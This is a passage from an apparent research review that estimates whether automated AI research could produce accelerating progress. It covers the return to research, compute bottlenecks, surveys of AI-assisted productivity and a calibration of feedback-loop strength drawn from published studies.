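So it matters whether AI's research judgement is improving, and on fixed problems it is improving quickly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems and compared their results with the best attempts from a group of 24 human experts. A model that matched an expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments counted as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". For leading models, this multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (95% confidence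 interval: 1.7 to 5 months).

Anthropic tested smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 higher 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 higher 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% shows that the models improved, but not that they had better judgement than the researchers, because the 129 moments were all ones where the researcher had chosen poorly.

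AI does worse when it has to come up with the project. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers published up to the end of 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. By its measure of similarity between ideas, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched each other. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models' different approaches weren't generally better. The six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may understate what the strongest can do.

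Chen and colleagues separate two skills that "research judgement" usually covers. One is evaluating a proposed direction, which researchers can test by comparing a model's verdicts with those of expert reviewers. In one such test of 1,099 proposals, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. The other skill is deciding which questions are worth considering and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering. A better scoring rule doesn't help with this, because someone has to choose the question before there is anything to score.

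AI might also make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. Wen and colleagues found that their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and they question whether research needs taste or just many varied attempts. Trying many ideas works when each experiment takes less than two hours, as theirs did. But Shi and colleagues estimated that a trial on the 30-billion-parameter model cost roughly a thousand times as much as one in earlier automated research on small models. With a fixed number of chips, an experiment on a bad idea uses compute that could have tested a better one, so judgement matters more as experiments get larger.

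### What passing the test would establish

Progress can still slow down even if a company's AI does all six steps and putting researchers back in would not improve the results. This happened at the invented company with no people and falling growth. In Anthropic's scenario of full automation, the pace depends on the available computing power and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

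*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states that an agent that revises its own code can keep accelerating only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. If that set stays fixed, improvement levels off. For example, an agent with ten useful changes within reach may find them all without help, but it can't find an eleventh unless one of the ten brings it within reach.

The AIDE² run shows how the two questions differ in practice. Nobody intervened for eight days, but the improvements did not speed up. The system accepted its first two rewrites within six attempts, while the last two took 38. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. They let the version from attempt 47 run the outer loop in place of the engineers' agent and gave each agent three runs of 50 attempts. The average final scores were almost the same, at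 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many attempts, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers called the test inconclusive.

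## Measuring the return when AI does all the research

The simplest case for working out whether a loop without people speeds up is a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Loop strength is r multiplied by s, which measures AI's effect on research effort as the percentage rise in effort when efficiency rises by one percent. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, s is one and loop strength equals r. While people still do some of the research, calculating loop strength requires measuring s separately.

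### From r to doubling times

Suppose r is one and a company has put 100 worker-years into research. To double efficiency, it has to double that total, which needs another 100 worker-years. The next doubling needs 200, and the one after that 400. The work doubles each time, but so does the AI workforce, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

For any other r, doubling efficiency once requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies that effort by 2^(1/r). The work needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor, while the workforce grows by a factor of two. Therefore:

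length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes a year, small differences in r have large effects on the total:

| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | About 53 years |
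| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |

At an r of 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years. At 1.2 it takes about four months.

Jones's equation for research leads to the same threshold. If research effort E rises in proportion to efficiency A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one.

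The simple rule assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and may have to share chips for experiments. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They multiply the exponent in the rule by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. Their central value for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. Ten doublings would then take about 15 years at an r of 0.7, and 8.6 years at 1.2. The threshold for r is still one, but progress slows down below it, or speeds up above it, much more gradually.

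Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below one, because the first doubling may be short. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The chips that trained a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so full automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce at once. Eth and Davidson suggest that the doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

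### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r from years in which people did nearly all the work. When efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these numbers gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Applying this estimate to full automation assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AI as they did for people.

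The best data come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves play. They converted these gains into the computing time the old version would need to match them, and used the number of tests as the research input. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value above one.

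For other kinds of software, they had only a single data point, an average growth rate over several years. Their central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All are above one, but none is statistically distinguishable from one, according to Epoch AI, where the three worked. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than these.

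Eth and Davidson started from the figure for image recognition, which covers only the efficiency of training. It leaves out gains from methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, and from research that gives models new abilities instead of reducing the computing power needed for existing ones. They thought each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r was 1 to 4. Because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

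Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates also includes two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central value of 1.89 for language models is the highest in the comparison.

| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
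| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed chips | None | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since those for fixed chips rest largely on judgement. Still, all but one of them include one.

### Why the estimates are weak

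The estimate of r depends heavily on which inputs one counts. Tadepalli counts staff at the leading companies. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would give an r above four. Counting computing power for experiments as well as staff would lower r to 0.8. Either staff count is defensible, because leading companies use ideas from outside, but much outside research has nothing to do with their models. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software.

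Efficiency growth is also uncertain. The AI workforce doubles when the cost of running models halves, but most of the historical data concern training costs. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to falling prices for running openly available models. After subtracting the effect of better hardware, these imply a 3.2-fold gain each year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The other half goes to three studies of training, whose estimates range from a gain of about 9% a year to a 2.7-fold gain. In simulations with a fuller model that also covers partial automation, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

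A more basic problem is that when two quantities both rise steadily, it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data behind the estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 66 years of data held about as much information on the separate exponents in Jones's equation as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Most people have other reasons to believe that research matters, but estimating r requires knowing how large its effect is.

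Staff numbers also become a worse measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. If AI's contribution goes uncounted, estimates from recent years will overstate r. Anyone who quotes a new estimate based on 2026 data should therefore say how it accounts for the work of AI agents.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Even if we knew r precisely, we couldn't tell how large an acceleration would be, because that also depends on how fast progress is when full automation arrives and how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden combined these factors in a simulation. It starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and the company's computing power stays constant from then on.

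In each run, the simulation draws values from four ranges:

- Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8.
- The initial r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The value of p is between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. As it does so, r falls towards zero.

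Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, with both software and computing power improving. They assumed that software had contributed half of that progress, so their three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvements.

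They also warned of "garbage in, garbage out", and described the results as strongly influenced by guesswork. The median r of 1.2 shows why. They built it up in six steps:

1. They started with the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training.
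4. They lowered it to 3 because the company can't add computing power for experiments.
5. They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales.
6. They lowered it to 1.2 because further improvements will probably get harder to find by 2030.

The doubling in the second step is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without that step, the final figure would halve to 0.6 and the typical run would slow down from the start.

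Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates at all at about 60%, which also depends on the range they chose for r. It is the share of that range above one when equal percentage changes are treated as equally likely. A range from 0.2 to 1.8, just as wide in percentage terms, would have given 27%.

Davidson and Houlden's other inputs are no more certain. They based the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct answers implied that software progress would become ten times faster, but whose separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied 28 times. To estimate how much room is left to improve, they compared AI training with human learning and then guessed how far human learning falls short of the best possible. For example, they thought that better learning material might make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient.

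The simulation is still useful for finding which assumptions matter. Predicting ten years of progress in one year generally requires assuming that software has a great deal of room to improve and that r stays high until most of that room is gone.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of experiments

Most AI research involves testing ideas, and tests need chips. If a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week and each AI researcher can prepare one a week, a 1,001st researcher would have no chips to run its experiment on. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to his view that software alone could produce an acceleration.

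How serious the problem is depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that researchers' wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing power. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company then increases its computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what different values would mean for a company with a fixed number of chips:

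- Above one, careful thinking can increasingly take the place of experiments. Progress accelerates if r is above one, as in the simple case.
- At exactly one, extra thinking always helps, but only in proportion to its share in research. If computing power has a two-thirds share, roughly its part of research spending, r has to be above three.
- Below one, the chips limit total research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of people could have set off the acceleration too. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

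For these conditions, r has to count both people and computing power as inputs. Tadepalli's figures then give 0.8, well short of three.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which suggests that thinking can readily replace computing power.

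But leading models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

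Neither result is solid. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. The number of full-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for research as for training. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

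The higher estimate is also sensitive to the method. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below one, in the range where chips limit progress.

### Cheaper experiments and larger models

Eth and Davidson reply that as better software makes training more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu answer that this doesn't help if the experiments have to grow along with the best models.

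Suppose a company has 900 units of computation for experiments and its best model takes 300 units to train, so it can run three full-size experiments. If training becomes three times as efficient, the company can reproduce the old model with 100 units and run nine experiments at that level of ability. But if it instead trains a better model with the same 300 units, it can still run only three experiments at the new level. Much of the disagreement is about whether the next improvement needs experiments at the old level or the new one.

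Companies already avoid many full-sized experiments by testing ideas on small models first. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that took less than a thousandth of the computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, being able to experiment at a thousandth of the size gives a company a one-time thousandfold increase in useful experiments. This speeds up research without changing the condition for acceleration. To overcome the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

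Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find other savings. They could remove errors before an experiment starts, choose tests more carefully and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving the code around a model. But a company that already stops every failed experiment early can't make that saving again, so an acceleration needs a continuing supply of new savings.

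Davidson and Houlden suggest asking how much slower progress would be if AI companies had a thirtieth of their researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the normal speed. Someone who answers "much slower" might expect more and quicker researchers to make progress much faster, but this doesn't necessarily follow. In the example with chips for 1,000 experiments, losing 900 of 1,000 researchers cuts research by 90%, while adding 900 does not increase it.

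Training time is another constraint, but Eth and Davidson think it would delay an acceleration, not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Shortening runs leaves less of each gain for making models more capable.

### Methods that help more in larger training runs

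Small experiments are a poor guide if a method's benefit changes with scale. After 2017, the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design for language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Most other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains that were about equal at every size. When they extended their measurements to training runs of the size common in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text supplied 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The innovations that help equally at every size multiplied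 efficiency by only 2.6 over the whole period.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of all progress to the transformer, compared with about 20% in the earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the standard estimate of a threefold gain each year.

This complicates any estimate of r. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern model every year, with more computation each time, and invents nothing. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, which falls further behind as training runs grow, but wouldn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. An estimate of r that used the 63% would count the effect of buying more chips as a return to research.

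The choice of efficiency figure greatly affects r in Tadepalli's calculation. Using only the gains that help equally at every size lowers r from 1.07 to about 0.1. Using the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han's experiments imply for 2019 to 2025 gives an r of about 0.7, if research staff grew as fast in those years as they have since 2022.

The value of 0.1 is too pessimistic as a forecast for a company with many chips. Such a company could still invent something as important as the transformer and would benefit from it immediately. At 2023 scale, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a gain of about 350-fold. But if the company's supply of chips stays fixed, the methods it already has stop becoming more valuable each year, so it depends entirely on new inventions.

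Such inventions may also be hard to recognise, since a method that will matter greatly at full size can look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues could still measure how the transformer's advantage grew with size, using models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable values), which is tiny by current standards. But they already knew that the transformer had succeeded, whereas a company searching for the next such design would have to make this comparison for every promising candidate.

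### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing statistics and that new experiments would now be more informative. They propose three kinds of experiment.

One experiment would measure how much progress comes from better data. If data explained most of it, they would consider a software-driven acceleration less likely. Patel and Han have since run such an experiment. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues began to do.

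The third would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. This bears most directly on Eth and Davidson's dispute with their critics. Whitfill and Wu also want to run randomised trials, because the companies in their data chose their own budgets, and whatever led a company to buy more chips may also have affected its research.

AI agents make such a trial easier because a company can run many identical copies. It could give some groups ten times as many agents with the same number of chips, and others ten times as many chips with the same number of agents. If the extra agents found almost as many additional improvements as the extra chips did, adding agents could substitute for much of the computing power. If they found hardly any, a larger AI workforce would do little to speed up research on a fixed stock of chips.

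Researchers may need computing power most when they have to confirm an idea at full size, and a trial on small models would not test this. Only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs could do so.

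## Measuring feedback while people and AI work together

Progress can start to accelerate while people still do much of the research. If r is 2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of a company's research effort, in the sense that 1% more AI work raises total effort by 0.6%, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI work. Each doubling then multiplies total effort by about 1.52, which is more than the increase in work required, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Loop strength is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, even though people and experiments still supply 40% of the effort.

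According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), a partly automated company's gains from better AI depend on three things: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 of them. Doubling the AI's speed cuts the project to 60 hours, a second doubling cuts it to 40, and a third cuts it to 30. The project can't take less than 20 hours unless AI takes over some of the work that people still do. A better model may both work faster on its existing tasks and take on new ones. While that is happening, s can be higher than AI's current share of the work suggests, but it falls again if the models stop taking on new tasks.

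### Three factors

Cunningham and colleagues don't try to model all of this. They argue that nobody understands well how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce research, but that one may still be able to measure how strongly the total responds to better AI. They split loop strength into three factors:

loop strength = return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

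The return to research is r. The response of effort to capability is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The response of capability to efficiency is the number of points models gain as efficiency rises.

The factors multiply because each step acts on the result of the previous step. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 index points, and each point adds 10% to research effort. The 1% gain then adds 0.65% to research effort, so s, which combines these two steps, is 0.65. If r is 1, this extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 0.65%, so loop strength is 0.65.

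If any one factor is close to zero, the loop is weak however large the others are.

The units of the index don't affect the measured feedback. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, models would gain twice as many points from the same rise in efficiency, but each point would add half as much research effort.

### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the three factors. They assumed that efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They used the slope of 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute for the response of capability to efficiency. Loop strength is therefore above one only if each index point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would reach the threshold if the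 switch from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, they looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks, and an influential one had found that it slowed developers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. In natural logarithms, the 9% becomes 0.087, and loop strength is:

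1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

At this strength, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, which raise research effort by 48%. But the next doubling takes twice as much work, so even with the extra effort it takes about 35% longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true loop strength even lower.

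But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the response may have grown in that time. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to grow, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have raised research effort by about 19%, and loop strength would now be about 1.1.

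### How little it takes to reverse the result

The value of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues used the standard estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list Ho's tenfold estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold while inputs triple, r is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. Each index point then has to add only about 7% to research effort to reach the threshold. The estimated 9% exceeds that, and loop strength is about 1.2. Progress would accelerate gently, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 6% less time than the last.

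With the other figures unchanged, Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year implies a loop strength anywhere between 0.36 and 2.

Combining a recent estimate of efficiency growth with an older estimate of input growth may be wrong, though, because the older estimate misses the surge in AI labour at companies such as OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues left this surge out because AI labour probably still made up a small part of research spending, and because their figure for efficiency growth was also from 2024. If AI labour makes up 10% of research spending and grows a hundredfold in a year, while everything else triples, research effort grows about 4.3-fold. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, r is then only 1.6, and loop strength falls back to 0.9.

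Spending data offer another way to estimate how much research effort rises with capability. An older study of how far developers can trade training against inference implies that one more index point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more AI workers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the AI workers' share of spending. With r at 1, loop strength would reach one only if that share were at least half, and at the lower end of the estimate even the whole budget would not be enough. With r at 2.1, a share between a quarter and a half would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. But it shows how useful figures on the companies' spending on AI labour would be.

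Even the slope of 6.5, which they consider the best measured of the three factors, is uncertain, because efficiency and compute may not be interchangeable. Some methods help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because companies were scaling up, so they looked for methods that work at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and might find them.

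### What workers' reports measure

According to METR (2026), the fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on the messaging service Slack. METR ran its own, more detailed survey between February and April 2026, asking 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

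One reason for the gap is that people change what they work on. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing changes to a program, at one hour each. AI then doubles the speed of programming but does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps dividing the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight program changes instead of four of each. One can measure the gain in three ways:

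- The old work of four documents and four changes now takes six hours instead of eight, which makes the engineer 33% more productive.
- The new work of four documents and eight changes would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the gain 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If documents and changes are equally important and each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, it might be 41%.

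The three measures move further apart as AI gets faster. If program changes used to take five hours and now take one, the three measures give gains of 67%, 200% and 124%. Asking how long a finished piece of work would have taken without AI gives the second measure, which is the highest. That measure includes what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although it adds little to the project.

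In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR (2026) treats these speedups as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since few people who work ten times as fast on such tasks create ten times as much value.

People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know this result, reported smaller gains in the 2026 survey than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI.

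Randomised trials don't depend on people's impressions, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) had problems with selection and compliance in its newer developer trial and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

Even an accurate speed-up multiplier for AI's help is not enough to calculate loop strength, which depends on how much the multiplier grows as models improve. If AI made a company's researchers ten times as productive last year and still does so this year with a better model, the response of effort to capability is zero. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is also a multiplier, so it has the same limitation.

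The median survey respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work twofold in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3-fold in March 2025. The best index scores rose by about 14 points over that year, so the 54% increase in the multiplier works out to 3% per point. With r at 1, loop strength would be 0.2. Respondents expected the multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller percentage increase than the year before, which doesn't suggest that the response is growing. But METR found most respondents through GitHub, universities and its own contacts, and people inside the leading AI companies may have had a different experience.

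Research also speeds up by less than the figures for staff productivity, because it needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by only about 59%, or 3% per index point.

| Assumptions | r | Extra effort per index point | Loop strength |
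|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| The same, but all of the gain came from the last eight points | 1 | 19% | 1.1 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.2 |
| Tenfold, with growth in AI labour counted | 1.6 | 9% | 0.9 |
| Tenfold, with staff a third of research effort | 2.1 | 3% | 0.4 |
| Gain in value reported in METR's survey | 1 | 3% | 0.2 |

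None of these combinations is absurd, so the calibration can't settle whether loop strength is above or below one, but it does show what a company would have to measure to find out.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure the benefit of extra capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others a model that scores five points lower. If each point adds 15% to research effort, the teams with the newer model should get about twice as much done, or about one and a half times as much if each point adds 9%. This would avoid asking people to imagine working without AI, since few of them still work that way. Where a trial isn't practical, METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers about the value of other people's work, because they may judge it less generously than people judge their own.

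### Counting lines of code

Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's memory. Fortune (2026), citing Anthropic's June essay, reported that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. How much research this represents depends on how code combines with the other work that engineers and researchers do.

Suppose coding used to take half their time, and one percent more code makes them half a percent more productive. Eight times as much code would then make them about 2.8 times as productive. If instead every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and discussion, even instant coding would free only half their time. They could then produce at most twice as much useful code as before, not eight times as much. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code isn't useful.

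Both may be true. If AI uses one and a half times as many lines as a person would for the same function, eight times as many lines amount to 5.3 times as much code. If half of that code does little for research, the useful amount has risen only 2.7-fold, and staff are about 1.6 times as productive. The same line count is therefore compatible with staff being 1.6 or 2.8 times as productive. Over the 16 index points of the calibration, productivity would rise by between 3% and 7% per point, before allowing for the share of research effort that comes from chips.

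The count also includes code for Anthropic's products. Improving a payment page, for example, may help fund research, but it doesn't make training more efficient.

### Growth spurts

A loop strength above one today may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard. A robot picks faster than people but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. Once a robot has cleared the lower branches, a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick. People keep picking at the top until someone builds a taller robot.

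By this account, each new generation of AI models quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then runs out of them. Running an agent once might accomplish as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice would not accomplish two weeks' work. In most of the models described so far, past research counts as a single quantity, so it doesn't matter whether progress came from many shallow improvements or a few deep ones. It matters a lot in the orchard model, because agents use up only the shallow ones.

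Evidence from spring 2026 fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked well together, which made training to the level of GPT-2 about 11% faster. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand. He described them as real improvements but not groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new training method that people invented, cut the time by 21%, while the AI-assisted records that Cunningham and Shetty examined each saved about 1%.

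Later, in July 2026, Cunningham and other colleagues at METR measured how much agents could improve results on this task for a given cost. People who had taken part in the contest said a 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. Stronger models may since have found harder improvements, as Cunningham and Shetty would expect.

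If AI progress depended on agents alone, it would accelerate only if each generation improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. In the apple example, this depends on how densely the apples grow. Suppose the robot gets half a centimetre taller with every apple. Where there are three apples per centimetre of height, growing by one centimetre brings three more within reach, and these add another 1.5 centimetres. Higher up, where there is only one apple per centimetre, the same growth adds half a centimetre. Feedback can therefore be above one for a while and then fall below it.

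In practice, progress may look smoother than this, because companies release models often and a discovery by people can open up new improvements for agents. Cunningham and Shetty also think that agents will do better on some parts of AI development than others. Testing different instructions for a finished model takes little compute, so agents can try many of them. Pretraining ideas take longer to test, and finding out whether they work at full size takes a lot of compute.

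The calibration leaves out another loop. When models need less computing power to run, a company can run more AI workers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the feedback from smarter models, and that the two together could exceed one when neither does alone. The same limit applies to this loop, though, because additional agents with the same abilities contribute little if agents soon exhaust the improvements they can find.

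### Acceleration in some abilities only

Only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow", contribute to the feedback loop. The "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy may not accelerate with them.

Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 10 and 8 months. They add 6, 4 and 2 points to a measure of broad ability, because models increasingly lack the right training data for the tasks it covers. Efficiency is accelerating, but the growth of broad ability slows from half a point a month during the first doubling to a quarter of a point a month during the third. Broad ability can accelerate too only if feedback is far enough above one to make up for the shrinking benefit of each doubling.

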